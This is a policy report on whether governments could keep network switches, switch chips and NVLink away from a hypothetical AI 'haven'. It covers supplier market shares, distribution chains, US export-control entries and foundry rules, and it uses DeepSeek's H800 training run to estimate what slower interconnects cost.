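Market researchers mostly count finished switches, so their figures cover equipment makers better than chip designers. Dell'Oro Group's *Ethernet More Than Doubles Size of InfiniBand as the Leading Fabric* (2026) estimates that Ethernet accounted for more than two-thirds of switch sales in AI clusters in 2025. Nvidia and Celestica, a Canadian contract manufacturer, together had nearly half of those Ethernet sales. Since Nvidia is also the main seller of InfiniBand, the two companies had up to about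 two-thirds of all AI cluster switch sales.

Their lead over other makers may be narrowing. In the first quarter of 2026, Dell'Oro Group (2026) ranked the American companies Arista and Cisco third and fourth for Ethernet in AI clusters, and Cisco gained the most share. Arista would have been very close to the top two if the ranking had counted equipment it had delivered but could not yet record as revenue. Celestica still led in the second quarter, according to Lightwave's *Ethernet broadens its lead in AI back-end networks*.

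The ranking changes when ordinary data-centre networks are included. Arista led that wider Ethernet market in the third quarter of 2025, according to Dell'Oro Group's *Data Center Switch Market Doubled in Three Years, Hits Record 3Q 2025* (2025). Celestica, Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer Accton gained the most share. The research firm IDC ranked Nvidia first by revenue for the first quarter of 2026, according to GMT8 Press (2026). IDC valued the whole Ethernet switch market, including switches for offices, at $15.4 billion in that quarter.

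The supply is more concentrated than it looks from these shares. Arista and Celestica design no large switch chips themselves and buy most of the ones they use from Broadcom. A coalition that persuaded Broadcom to refuse to sell would affect several of the leading equipment makers at once.

The available figures for chips alone come from the sellers. Charlie Kawwas, who runs Broadcom's semiconductor business, said in September 2026 that nearly all the largest AI cloud companies used Tomahawk 6, including those that do not buy Broadcom's accelerators. Tan said that networking made up almost 40%, or about $4.3 billion, of the company's AI revenue in the quarter he reported in June. That figure includes network products other than switch chips, so it does not give a market share.

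### How much a seller knows about the user

Nvidia and Broadcom sell differently, which affects how well each could keep its products out of a haven. Since buying the network company Mellanox, Nvidia has preferred to sell network products as part of complete servers, according to heise online's *Broadcom*. Its 2026 range consists of whole cabinets, including one filled with Spectrum-6 switches. NVLink switches sold this way come in the same cabinet as dozens of GPUs, so there is little doubt about what the equipment is for.

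Even so, Nvidia often does not deal with the final user. Other equipment makers build its parts into systems and sell those. The Next Platform roughly estimates that buyers paid between $275 billion and $325 billion in 2025 for machines containing Nvidia GPUs, and that about $190 billion of this went to Nvidia. For many of these sales, Nvidia would have to rely on the equipment maker to check who the user was.

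Broadcom is further from the user because it sells merchant switch chips, which any equipment maker can build into its own products. "We're in the chip business only," its finance chief, Kirsten Spears, said on the June call. Buyers include HPE Juniper, an American equipment maker, and DriveNets, an Israeli company that planned to release two Tomahawk 6 systems in the third quarter of 2026, according to Telecompaper's *DriveNets prepares Q3 release of Tomahawk 6-powered rack systems*. Marvell works in a similar way. In October 2026, the Taiwanese manufacturer CyberTAN showed a prototype switch designed around Marvell's T100 chip (CyberTAN, 2026).

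Cisco builds its G300 chip into its own switches, which gives it a direct relationship with many users or their resellers. It also supplies chips to cloud companies that design their own equipment.

Suppose a haven's front company wants a hundred switches with Broadcom chips. Broadcom sells the chips to a contract manufacturer in Taiwan, which builds them into standard switches. A distributor buys several thousand of these for stock, and a reseller in another country orders a hundred for the front company, which describes itself as a cloud provider. Broadcom knows about its sale to the manufacturer, and the manufacturer knows about its sale to the distributor. Only the reseller has met the customer, and the reseller may know nothing about AI clusters or may not want to ask.

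The software need not keep the buyer in contact with the switch's maker. A switch needs an operating system, and the maker's own often requires a licence and regular updates, which give the maker a chance to notice where the switch is. SONiC (Software for Open Networking in the Cloud) is an open-source alternative that anyone can install. Cisco describes it as the foundation of many of the largest cloud companies' networks. SONiC works with the chip through a standard layer called the Switch Abstraction Interface, so operators can use it on chips from different designers. Marvell's whole Teralynx range, from 12.8 to 102.4 terabits, supports both SONiC and the interface, according to DataCenterNews.

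A haven could therefore run its network without needing anything from the chip designer or the equipment maker after the purchase. Losing their technical support would make a large training network difficult to run well, but a haven that could hire engineers who had worked at a large cloud company would probably manage.

The number of switches already in use would make tracing harder still. Morgan reports that by 2025 Marvell had sold chips with a total of more than 20 million ports at 400 gigabits per second, and estimates that this means about 1.25 million switches. That is only 16 ports per switch. The smallest mass-produced Teralynx chip he mentions has capacity for 32, so 625,000 is a more likely upper limit.

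The 60-day training run for Llama 3.1 405B would need about 92,000 such ports in a full three-tier network. That is less than 0.5% of the ports Marvell had sold, and Marvell is far from the largest supplier. Most of its chips are probably in ordinary cloud data centres that will keep them until they wear out or become obsolete. After that, many could reach the second-hand market, where neither Marvell nor the original equipment maker is involved in the sale.

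### Chinese companies that use American chips

Chinese cloud companies are among the customers for large American switch chips. The clearest recent example is Alibaba, which designed its own router, Quantum Cat, around Cisco's 51.2-terabit Silicon One P200 chip. The router runs SONiC, an open-source network operating system. In Cisco's October 2026 announcement, Dennis Cai, who leads Alibaba Cloud's network infrastructure, said the company had deployed the router "at massive scale" in its backbone network.

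A backbone connects data centres, so these routers are not evidence that Alibaba uses Cisco chips inside its AI clusters. However, Cisco sells the P200 partly to connect AI clusters at different sites so that they can work on one job. The chip has the same capacity as the chips in the clusters OpenAI has used for frontier training.

Broadcom's products have reached Chinese cloud companies too. The Next Platform reported in 2025 that large cloud operators in both the United States and China had tested a version of Tomahawk 5 with built-in optics, but it did not name them or say whether any had placed a large order. The IEEE ComSoc blog lists a Shanghai company, Shanghai Lichan Technology, among the partners that welcomed the switches based on Cisco's newest chip, the G300, but this does not show that Cisco has delivered any to China.

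With Alibaba's router, Cisco deals directly with the company that will use the chip, without one of the usual middlemen, so it knows more about where the chip will go than Broadcom would in the front company example. Once Alibaba has the routers, though, Cisco cannot physically prevent it from moving or selling them. The Chinese government would be much better able to do so.

China's place in the agreement matters for American chips as well as Chinese ones, because its cloud companies already hold American switch chips that a haven might want. If China helped lead the coalition, it could stop its companies from passing switches to a haven. If it stayed outside, the coalition could only limit what those companies bought next.

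### Which governments could stop the supply

The United States is in the best position to act alone. Nvidia, Broadcom, Marvell and Cisco are all American, so Washington could order every current supplier of 102.4-terabit chips to refuse to sell to a haven. The same order would also cut off those companies' NVLink, InfiniBand and 51.2-terabit products. The haven would then have to look for new chips from smaller designers such as Xsight Labs, or from Chinese makers if China allowed it.

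An American order would be weaker further down the supply chain, unless American law also covered resale abroad. Celestica is Canadian, Accton and CyberTAN are Taiwanese, and resellers operate almost everywhere. A switch in a warehouse in a third country is under that country's control, whoever designed its chip. To reach those switches, the United States would need other governments to impose and enforce similar rules.

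Taiwan could halt production of the newest chips from Broadcom, Marvell and Cisco by stopping TSMC, but this would harm the coalition far more than the haven. It could more realistically threaten to cut off a designer that sold to havens, and this threat would be more believable against a small company than against Broadcom. The threat matters most for designers outside American jurisdiction, because they would probably need TSMC to make chips that match the newest ones. Taiwan could also apply ordinary export controls to switches that Accton, CyberTAN and others build in or sell from its territory.

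Israel's influence comes from its chip designers. The Israeli company Mellanox became the core of Nvidia's network business, and Cisco's Silicon One chips came from a team at Leaba, an Israeli start-up that Cisco bought in 2016. If Israel stayed out of the coalition, Xsight Labs might be free to sell to a haven. If Israel joined, it could forbid those sales and bar its engineers from working on a haven's own chips. Israel alone could not stop sales of Spectrum-6 or the G300, because the designs are finished and American companies own them.

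The United States, Taiwan and Israel could therefore cut off most of the new supply of the largest switch chips made outside China. Other countries that joined would mainly help control switches that have already left the factory. Canada would matter because of Celestica's role in supplying AI clusters, and so would any country with large data centres or a busy trade in used equipment.

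## Do export controls already cover switches?

The United States could order Nvidia, Broadcom, Marvell and Cisco to stop selling switches to a haven, but its current export controls would not stop those sales by themselves. The controls restrict most switches only lightly and are much stricter about particular buyers and uses. This section relies on the text of American regulations and law firms' summaries of them. These rules mainly target China, and their drafters did not have an AI haven in mind.

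### How the control list treats a switch

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. Its Commerce Control List gives each kind of item an entry with a short code and one or more reasons for control. An exporter checks those reasons against the destination to see whether it needs a licence and, if it does, looks for an exception that removes the requirement. Manufacturers normally classify their own products and can ask BIS for a ruling if they are unsure.

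Four entries could apply to a network switch.

| Entry | Switches it could cover | Where an exporter needs a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 5A002 | Those that encrypt the traffic they carry | Everywhere except Canada, unless an exception for encryption products applies |
| 5A992.c | Those that encrypt traffic but count as mass-market products | A few countries, such as Iran and North Korea |
| 5A991 | Most other network switches | The same few countries |
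| 4A003.g | Those specially designed to combine the performance of several computers | China, Russia and some others, since an exception covers most of the world |

Sanctions on a whole country, such as those on Russia, can add licence requirements to any of these.

Which of the first three entries applies to a switch depends on encryption. According to eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the government's online copy of the list, 5A002 covers network equipment that can encrypt data with a symmetric key longer than 56 bits, which includes practically all modern encryption. But the entry excludes switches and routers that use encryption only for "operations, administration or maintenance", such as protecting an engineer's password during a login, and that follow published or commercial standards. 5A002 therefore doesn't cover a switch that forwards packets without encrypting them, regardless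 of its speed.

Some switches encrypt traffic, for instance to protect data on cables between buildings. Those that don't qualify as mass-market products fall under 5A002, but the exporter can often use the exception. A haven could easily do without encryption inside its own cluster, so a coalition would gain little from this entry.

The fourth entry, 4A003.g, is closer to what a coalition would want. It covers equipment "specially designed" for aggregating the performance of computers through external connections faster than 2 gigabytes per second per link. That is 16 gigabits per second, and a port on a current AI switch runs at 800. The speed threshold excludes almost nothing in a modern data centre, so whether a switch is covered depends on the words "specially designed". Under the export rules, equipment is, roughly, specially designed if its development gave it the particular properties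 that the entry describes.

The wording leads to different answers for the three kinds of switch:

- An InfiniBand switch is the likeliest to fall under 4A003.g, because InfiniBand comes from supercomputing and its main use is to make many computers work on one job.
- An NVLink switch has the same purpose and faster links. However, the entry excludes internal connections such as backplanes, and the NVLink switches in a GB200 cabinet connect GPUs inside that cabinet. This argument will get weaker if Nvidia extends NVLink across several cabinets, as it plans to.
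- An Ethernet switch is usually a general-purpose product, which points to 5A991, or to one of the encryption entries if it encrypts traffic. A model that its maker developed for AI clusters would be harder to describe as general-purpose.

These are interpretations of the text, and a manufacturer or BIS could classify a particular model differently. The entry also excludes "network access controllers", so it probably doesn't cover ordinary network cards.

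Even a switch that clearly fell under 4A003.g could go to many possible havens without a licence. License Exception GBS, which applies to this entry, covers many countries, including Brazil, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but not China or Russia. If one of the covered countries became a haven, BIS would have to change the rule before it could stop these sales.

### Why the AI chip entries miss switches

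The strict controls on AI hardware are in two other entries, 3A090 for powerful chips and 4A090 for computers, assemblies and components that contain them. Both depend on a measure called total processing performance, or TPP. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that TPP is twice a chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, times the number of bits in each operation. For an H100, the doubled rate is about 989.5 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives a TPP of 15,832. The main threshold in 3A090 is 4,800.

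A switch chip moves data and does very little arithmetic. Some of Nvidia's switches add up numbers passing through them, which reduces the traffic when GPUs pool their results, so their TPP is not quite zero. But even if a 102.4-terabit-per-second chip did one addition on every number that reached it, its TPP would be at most about 102, because the additions per second times the bits in each number could not exceed the bits arriving per second. Counting each addition as a full multiply-accumulate would double that to about 205, which is still less than a twentieth of the threshold.

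The control list also has ".z" entries, which apply the AI chip rules to equipment already listed elsewhere. Entry 4A003.z.2 covers 4A003.g equipment that also meets the performance thresholds in 4A090. That requires a chip powerful enough to fall under 3A090, which an ordinary switch doesn't contain.

4A090 probably doesn't cover switches that lack a controlled chip, though its wording leaves some doubt. Its heading also mentions "related equipment" for the computers it covers, and a strict official might argue that an NVLink switch is related equipment for a GPU server. But the items listed under the heading are only computers, assemblies and components that contain a controlled chip, and BIS would have had little reason to write 4A003.z.2 if the heading already covered every switch made for such servers.

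A switch can still fall under these rules because of the equipment it ships with. A GB200 cabinet contains 72 controlled GPUs, so an exporter who needs a licence for the cabinet also needs one for the NVLink switches inside it. If the same switches were sold separately, for instance as spare parts, the weaker entries would probably apply. A coalition that wanted to keep a haven from repairing its cabinets or reusing their GPUs would have to close this gap.

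### Restrictions on the buyer and the use

On the American export control list, GPUs have their own entries with a performance threshold, and nothing similar exists for switch chips. The Next Platform therefore appears to have misdescribed the list in June 2025, when it wrote that the controls apply to switch chips in the same way as to GPUs. Alibaba's large-scale use of Cisco's 51.2-terabit chip also suggests that there is no general ban on selling large switch chips to China, although Cisco could have had a licence.

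The statement makes more sense as a description of Huawei's position, which the article was discussing at that point. Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019, a list of organisations for which exporters need a licence even when they could send the same goods freely to another buyer in the same country. Special rules extend the requirement to many foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, which is why Huawei cannot use TSMC. A Broadcom switch chip could therefore need a licence if sold to Huawei but not if sold to a different Chinese company.

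A coalition could quickly restrict switch exports to a haven by listing the companies that run its AI projects. But a list of names only works against known buyers, and the haven could set up a new company every time BIS listed an old one. An export control entry for switches would apply to every buyer in the haven from the start.

American rules also restrict some uses. In October 2022, BIS created a control on goods for supercomputers in China, and a year later it extended the control to more countries, as Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) describes. An exporter needs a licence for specified goods if it knows they will go into such a machine. A system counts as a supercomputer if it can perform at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second within about 1,200 cubic metres. Roughly 1,500 H100s can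 reach that speed at peak, so a large AI cluster can qualify. The control covers only some entries on the US export control list, so whether a particular switch needs a licence depends on which entry it falls under.

This is probably the nearest thing to an existing control on switches for AI clusters. But it depends on what the exporter knows, and switches often pass through several companies before they reach the user.

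### The rule that once limited links

The United States once used link speed to decide which AI chips needed a licence. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced the first broad controls on AI chips for China on 7 October 2022. The original version of 3A090 applied only to chips that had enough processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions.

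The control covered only chips that met both tests, so a manufacturer could avoid it by selling a chip that failed either one. Nvidia kept the processing power and slowed the links between chips. Its A100 had an NVLink bandwidth of exactly 600 gigabytes per second, and the A800, the version for China, had 400. The later H800 also had 400, compared with 900 for the H100. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s.

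BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* removed the link test in October 2023. According to Mondaq, a chip now needs a licence if it exceeds either the old performance threshold or a new one for performance density. The density threshold stops buyers from combining many smaller chips that each stay under the performance limit. After the change, the A800 and H800 needed licences too.

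Removing the link test therefore made the chip controls stricter, but it also took away the only part of 3A090 that depended on networking. Even the original version would not have covered switches. A 51.2-terabit switch chip moves 12,800 gigabytes per second in both directions combined, about 21 times the old limit, but it would not have met the processing test.

If BIS had controlled chips based on the link test alone, the limit would have corresponded to a switching capacity of 2.4 terabits per second. Switches far smaller than those in AI clusters exceed that, so BIS could not have applied it to switches without controlling a lot of ordinary equipment.

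The episode also shows how quickly a manufacturer can redesign a product around a published number. A switch maker could do the same by selling a 50-terabit version of its 51.2-terabit chip if the rule began at 51.2. Setting the threshold well below the speed of the chips it is meant to restrict would make this harder.

### Linked data centres in the November 2026 rule

BIS's newest rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", took effect on 19 November 2026. It is mainly meant to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the AI chips that they cannot buy. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that AI chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to, or for, companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another place under an American arms embargo. By National Law Review's calculation, 758 H100s are enough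 to pass the threshold.

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule covers AI chips, the equipment that contains them, and related software and technology. The rule creates no control on switches. Networks matter only because the 12 million TPP can be spread over several "linked data centers". Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes these as separate sites connected, physically or digitally, by networking infrastructure so that they operate as a single pool.

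Suppose a Chinese company rents 400 H100s at each of two sites in Europe. Each site provides about 6.3 million TPP, which is below the threshold. If the sites are linked, their total of about 12.7 million exceeds the threshold, and a supplier that knows about the arrangement needs a licence to send either site more chips.

None of the summaries mentions a minimum link speed. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), sites with only a digital link between them also count under the American rule if they work as one, for instance by pooling their resources, dividing up the work or keeping copies of each other's data. Sites can replicate data over quite slow connections. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement instead counts chips as one set once the links between their servers exceed 25 gigabits per second. The American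 approach is harder to avoid by slowing a link, but it could count sites together that would make a poor training cluster.

For a coalition, the rule is more useful as a model than as a control on switches. It applies after the sale, so a data centre that starts serving a restricted company on this scale needs permission to continue. The new rule also requires licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies, and it lets BIS add more countries. BIS could use this to restrict AI chips for a new haven fairly quickly, but to restrict switches it would first have to write a new entry or change an old one.

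### Ordering a switch chip from a foundry

A haven that could not buy switch chips might try to design its own and have a foundry make them. The American rules on this route are much stricter, partly by accident.

In January 2025, BIS tried to make it harder for designers to get AI chips from foreign foundries under a false description. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added checks for foundries and chip packaging companies. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) explains that these companies must start by presuming that any "applicable advanced logic integrated circuit" they want to export belongs in 3A090.a, the strictest part of the AI chip entry, and was designed for data centres.

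The definition is based on the manufacturing process and includes logic chips made at 16 or 14 nanometres and below. TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometre switch chips all meet it, although they would never reach the performance threshold.

ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators* lists three ways to overcome the presumption:

1. BIS has approved the designer, or the designer counts as "authorized" because it meets certain conditions. The designer also has to attest that the chip falls below the threshold.
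2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and attests to what it can do.
3. A packaging company that BIS has approved does the packaging and makes a similar attestation.

Broadcom, Nvidia, Marvell and Cisco were all on the first list of approved designers, so the presumption means little more than paperwork for them. An unlisted designer would have to use the second or third route, which depend mainly on the number of transistors. The basic limit is 30 billion for the finished package. Nvidia says its 51.2-terabit Spectrum-4 switch chip has 100 billion, so a chip of similar complexity from an unlisted designer would exceed the limit.

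According to National Law Review, the November 2026 rule closed the second and third routes if the designer or its ultimate parent is in China, in another country where AI chips already needed a licence, or in one of the five newly restricted countries. A foundry now also needs a licence to send an advanced chip that falls under 3A090.a to any destination if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorised.

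A large switch chip from an unlisted designer would therefore almost certainly fall under the controls. TSMC would have to presume that it was an AI chip. The designer could not rebut that presumption itself, and the chip would probably have too many transistors for the other ways of rebutting it. BIS could still grant a licence. This is an inference from the rules, because the law firms discuss AI chips but not switches.

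The same rules could affect existing competitors. Designers headquartered in Israel cannot qualify as authorised, so Holland & Knight expects them to face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. Xsight Labs would need that approval to use TSMC without a licence for each transfer. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) lets designers in the United States' closer partner countries count as authorised until 31 December 2026 without applying. After that date, an applicant can keep the status for 180 days while it waits for a decision.

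The presumption applies only when a foundry or packaging company exports the chip. Once Broadcom has its chips, it classifies and sells them under the ordinary entries, as do the companies that build switches with them. The rules could therefore stop a haven from having its own switch chip made at TSMC while letting it buy Broadcom's through a distributor. They would not stop a willing Chinese foundry from making the haven's chip.

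### What a control on switches could measure

A coalition that wanted a proper control on switches would have to decide whether to base it on the switch's total capacity, the speed of its ports, the quantity a customer buys, or the purpose of the purchase. Each choice would affect different ordinary buyers.

Total capacity is the simplest to check, because makers publish it. A limit at 51.2 terabits per second would mostly affect cloud companies and telephone networks. Alibaba's backbone router, for example, would need a licence. But a haven could still use 25.6-terabit chips, and the 60-day Llama 3.1 run would need only about 1,440 of them.

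To make the network hard to build, the coalition would have to control much smaller switches. With eight planes like DeepSeek's, the same cluster would need about 2,890 switches of 12.8 terabits, 8,100 of 6.4 terabits, or 25,400 of 3.2 terabits. Only the last of these looks like a serious obstacle, and to limit the haven to 3.2-terabit switches, the coalition would have to control everything larger. A 3.2-terabit switch has 32 ports at 100 gigabits per second, which is ordinary equipment for a company's own data centre. Under such controls, many hospitals, universities and banks in the haven would need licences to replace their switches.

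The coalition's rule would also need to set limits for both the chip and the finished switch. If it limited only chips, a builder could put six smaller ones in a box and sell the result as one large switch. If it limited only finished switches, the haven could import loose chips and build the boxes itself.

Port speed is a worse measure. If the coalition banned ports faster than 100 gigabits, a haven could still run a 51.2-terabit chip as 512 ports of 100 gigabits each. With network cards that can use several planes, it could then connect even more accelerators than it could with fewer, faster ports. Port speed limits also become outdated quickly. The 16-gigabit limit in 4A003.g is already below the 25 gigabits of an ordinary server connection, so without the words "specially designed", the entry would cover a large share of all data-centre switches.

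The coalition could instead let each customer buy a limited amount of switching capacity per year without a licence. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, had a similar allowance for AI chips of 26.9 million TPP per customer per year, or about 1,700 H100s. BIS announced within months that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

A switch allowance of 1,200 terabits per second, or about 24 switches of 51.2 terabits per second each, would connect 1,000 accelerators at 400 gigabits per second each in a full two-tier network. Small companies would not reach the limit, but a growing cloud provider might exceed it with its first large data center. A haven could also get around the limit by splitting its order among front companies or saving up allowances from year to year.

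A control on end use would disturb ordinary trade the least. The coalition could require a licence for a switch of any size if the seller knew that it would connect more than a set amount of AI computing power in a haven. It could also copy two parts of the November rule. If a data centre will not give an exporter enough information about its customers, the exporter must presume that the use is forbidden unless it can resolve the doubt. The rule also requires permission for a later change of use, so a data centre would break it by buying switches for ordinary cloud services and then moving them to an AI cluster without permission.

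A licence rule that depends on what the seller knows would work best for large direct sales, such as Nvidia's cabinets or Cisco's dealings with Alibaba. It would work badly for standard Ethernet switches sold through distributors, because the seller would rarely know enough to need a licence. The coalition could combine this rule with a capacity threshold. Sellers would have to identify the final user of every switch above a moderate capacity, such as 12.8 terabits per second, but would need a licence only if the user is in a haven or refuses to explain the purchase. Most legitimate buyers would then have to complete paperwork but would not be refused.

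Any of these controls would also have to cover switches made outside the United States. American law does not automatically apply to a switch built in Taiwan around a chip made in Taiwan, even if Broadcom designed the chip. For AI chips, BIS solved this with a foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology. According to National Law Review, the rule keeps a controlled chip under American control even after a foreign company builds it into a server. A control on switches would need a similar provision, or matching laws in Taiwan and the other countries where companies build and resell switches.

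## What does a cluster lose without NVLink?

A coalition could also try to withhold NVLink, the scale-up network inside Nvidia's servers and cabinets. A cluster without it would train large models more slowly, but a haven that owns Nvidia's main training GPUs almost always has NVLink already. The evidence comes from published training runs, Nvidia's benchmarks of its own products, and an American export rule that led Nvidia to sell China a GPU with slower links.

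### Traffic within a layer

Operators need the scale-up network mainly for tensor parallelism and expert parallelism. Both divide a single layer of the model among several accelerators, which must then exchange data in every layer.

In tensor parallelism, the GPUs that share a layer add up their partial results. Llama 3.1 405B represents each token as 16,384 numbers of two bytes each, so the partial results for 8,192 tokens take up 268 megabytes. If eight GPUs share the layer, each sends 2 × 7/8 of that amount, or 470 megabytes, to compute the sum. Training requires four of these sums per layer, two on the way forward through the model and two on the way back, so each GPU sends about 1.9 gigabytes per layer.

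On an H100, this takes about 4 milliseconds over NVLink, which carries 450 gigabytes per second in each direction, and 38 milliseconds over a 400-gigabit network card. The layer's arithmetic takes about 50 milliseconds at 40% of the GPU's peak speed. If the GPU did no arithmetic while sending data, moving this traffic from NVLink to the card would make the layer take about 60% longer.

Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small sub-networks called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. The operator places different experts on different accelerators, so each token has to travel to its experts and the results have to travel back. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a technical report from Nvidia, gives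 a formula for the traffic that each GPU sends in one direction:

- Numbers sent = T × K × h × (E − 1)/E

T is the number of tokens on the GPU, K the number of experts each token is sent to, h the number of numbers that represent a token, and E the number of GPUs that share the experts. For V3, K is 8 and h is 7,168. With 4,096 tokens on each of 64 GPUs, each GPU sends about 231 million numbers per layer. DeepSeek uses one byte per number to send tokens to the experts and two to return the results, which comes to 694 megabytes per GPU per layer in the forward pass alone.

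That takes 14 milliseconds over a 400-gigabit card, and the arithmetic takes about 13 milliseconds at the speed DeepSeek reached. A GPU that waited for each exchange would therefore sit idle about half the time. In the same report, Nvidia's engineers estimate that this traffic would take up nearly 50% of each training step with standard software on eight-GPU servers.

Newer systems have roughly doubled the speed of both links, so NVLink is still about nine times as fast as the network port, based on figures in *Mixture-of-Kittens* (Sul, Brown and colleagues, 2026).

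Nvidia's engineers advise operators to keep expert and tensor traffic within NVLink where possible, and to use pipeline parallelism between servers because it needs much less communication. NVLink therefore determines how many accelerators can share a layer efficiently, and so how much useful work each one does, but it doesn't limit how many a cluster can have.

### Nvidia sells NVLink with the GPUs

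Nvidia's standard training server contains eight GPUs and the switch chips that connect them. *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026) describes one with eight H200s, each with 900 gigabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth, counting both directions. According to *FastAFD* (2026), the larger NVL72 cabinet has 18 nodes with four GPUs each. Its NVLink switches sit in nine separate trays in the same cabinet.

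A buyer of either product gets the accelerators and the NVLink switches together. If the coalition already refuses to sell these accelerators to a haven, refusing NVLink adds very little. The refusal also doesn't affect servers the haven bought earlier, because their links will work without Nvidia's help until they break.

The clearest exception is the NVL72's switch trays, which the haven might want to buy as spares. Each GPU in the cabinet divides its NVLink bandwidth among all the switch chips, so losing one of the nine trays would remove roughly a ninth of the bandwidth. A coalition that refused to sell spares could slowly degrade the haven's cabinets, though the haven could take trays from one cabinet to repair the others. The refusal would do more harm to a haven with only the GPU nodes, for instance from a dismantled cabinet. Those GPUs can reach one another over NVLink only through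 the switch trays, and would otherwise have to use slower connections.

Upgrades are less of a loophole because new switches would not make old GPUs communicate faster than their NVLink ports allow, and replacing the GPU nodes would mean buying new accelerators.

A haven also can't easily join its eight-GPU servers into a larger NVLink group. In 2022, Nvidia announced a system that would have joined 256 H100s this way. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) reports that Nvidia never put it into production because it was too expensive, used too much power and was too unreliable. If Nvidia extends NVLink across several cabinets, as it now plans to, the switches between cabinets could become a separate product. Withholding them would then limit the size of the NVLink group without affecting the GPUs inside each cabinet.

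Nvidia also sells some GPUs as plug-in cards. These communicate through PCI Express, the ordinary connection between a computer and its components, and NVLink joins them, at most, in groups of two or four through a small bridge. PCI Express 5.0 gives a card about 64 gigabytes per second in each direction, which is closer to the speed of a network port than to that of NVLink. A haven that used such cards would already have little or no NVLink, so withholding it would have almost no effect.

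Another exception is NVLink Fusion, a programme Nvidia announced in May 2025 to let other companies build NVLink connections into their own processors. An accelerator made this way would still need Nvidia's switches to form a large group, so Nvidia could withhold NVLink without withholding the accelerator. However, the designer needs Nvidia's cooperation from the start, which a haven could not expect to get. The exception therefore matters mainly if a haven acquires another company's Fusion chips without the switches.

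### What DeepSeek did with slower links

No company is publicly known to have lost NVLink altogether. The closest example is the H800, a GPU whose NVLink bandwidth Nvidia cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second to comply with the American export rule of October 2022. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in 2024 and explained how it had adapted to the lower bandwidth.

DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism during training because it was inefficient over the slower links. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), careful use of memory let the company train without it. DeepSeek instead divided the layers among servers and scheduled expert traffic to move while the GPUs were calculating.

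It also restricted which experts a token could use. V3 has 256 experts per layer, plus one that every token uses. DeepSeek spread the 256 evenly across eight servers and limited each token to experts on at most four of them. If a token needed several experts on the same server, it crossed the InfiniBand network only once, and NVLink then passed it to the right GPUs. Without the limit, a token's eight experts could have been on eight different servers and required eight copies of the token, so the limit at least halved the worst case. DeepSeek also sent outgoing tokens as 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, which halved that part of the traffic.

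The whole training run took 2.788 million GPU hours on 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek estimated the cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rent of $2 per GPU hour, so the figure doesn't show what a haven would pay to buy the cluster. The run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, by the rule of six operations per parameter per token and counting only the 37 billion parameters used for each token. This is more than three times the limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement.

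DeepSeek did describe problems. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* reports that during training, up to 20 of the processing units on each H800 handled communication instead of calculating. The chip has 132 of them, so this is about 15%. The difference in speed between NVLink and InfiniBand also made the software harder to write. An H100 cluster would have had some of the same problems, because most of this traffic crosses between servers with either chip.

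The slower links do not seem to have slowed training much. DeepSeek's cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens a day, or about 1,540 per second for each H800. Nvidia's engineers later trained the same model on 1,024 H100s and reported 1,412 tokens per second for each GPU. This doesn't show that the H800 is faster, because the setups differ and DeepSeek had designed its model and software for each other. But DeepSeek, using slower links, at least matched the speed that Nvidia's general-purpose software reached with full-speed ones.

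The H800 still had a fairly good scale-up network. Its NVLink carried 200 gigabytes per second in each direction, four times as much as DeepSeek's network cards, and DeepSeek relied on it to distribute tokens within each server. A haven without NVLink would lose that connection too.

American policy has since moved away from slowed links. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the United States began to consider licences for selling the H200 to China case by case. The H200 has the full NVLink bandwidth of 900 gigabytes per second.

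### How much faster is a 72-GPU group?

The H800 run is now two years old, and newer Nvidia systems have much larger NVLink groups. A haven might be limited to eight-GPU servers while companies elsewhere train on NVL72 cabinets. The best evidence on that difference comes from *Performance*, a page of Nvidia's own training benchmarks. It covers the GB200, which Nvidia sells in 72-GPU cabinets, and the B200, a similar GPU in eight-GPU servers. The table gives speeds in tokens per second per GPU.

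| Model | GPUs used | GB200, groups of 72 | B200, groups of 8 | Advantage of the larger group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 256 | 4,021 | 2,790 | 44% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 64 | 15,754 | 13,722 | 15% |
| Qwen3 30B | 8 | 26,373 | 26,695 | −1% |

In the last row, with only eight GPUs, both systems can keep all the traffic on NVLink, and they run at practically the same speed. This suggests that most of the gap in the other rows comes from the size of the NVLink group. By these figures, a haven would need 44% more GPUs to train DeepSeek-V3 as quickly on eight-GPU servers.

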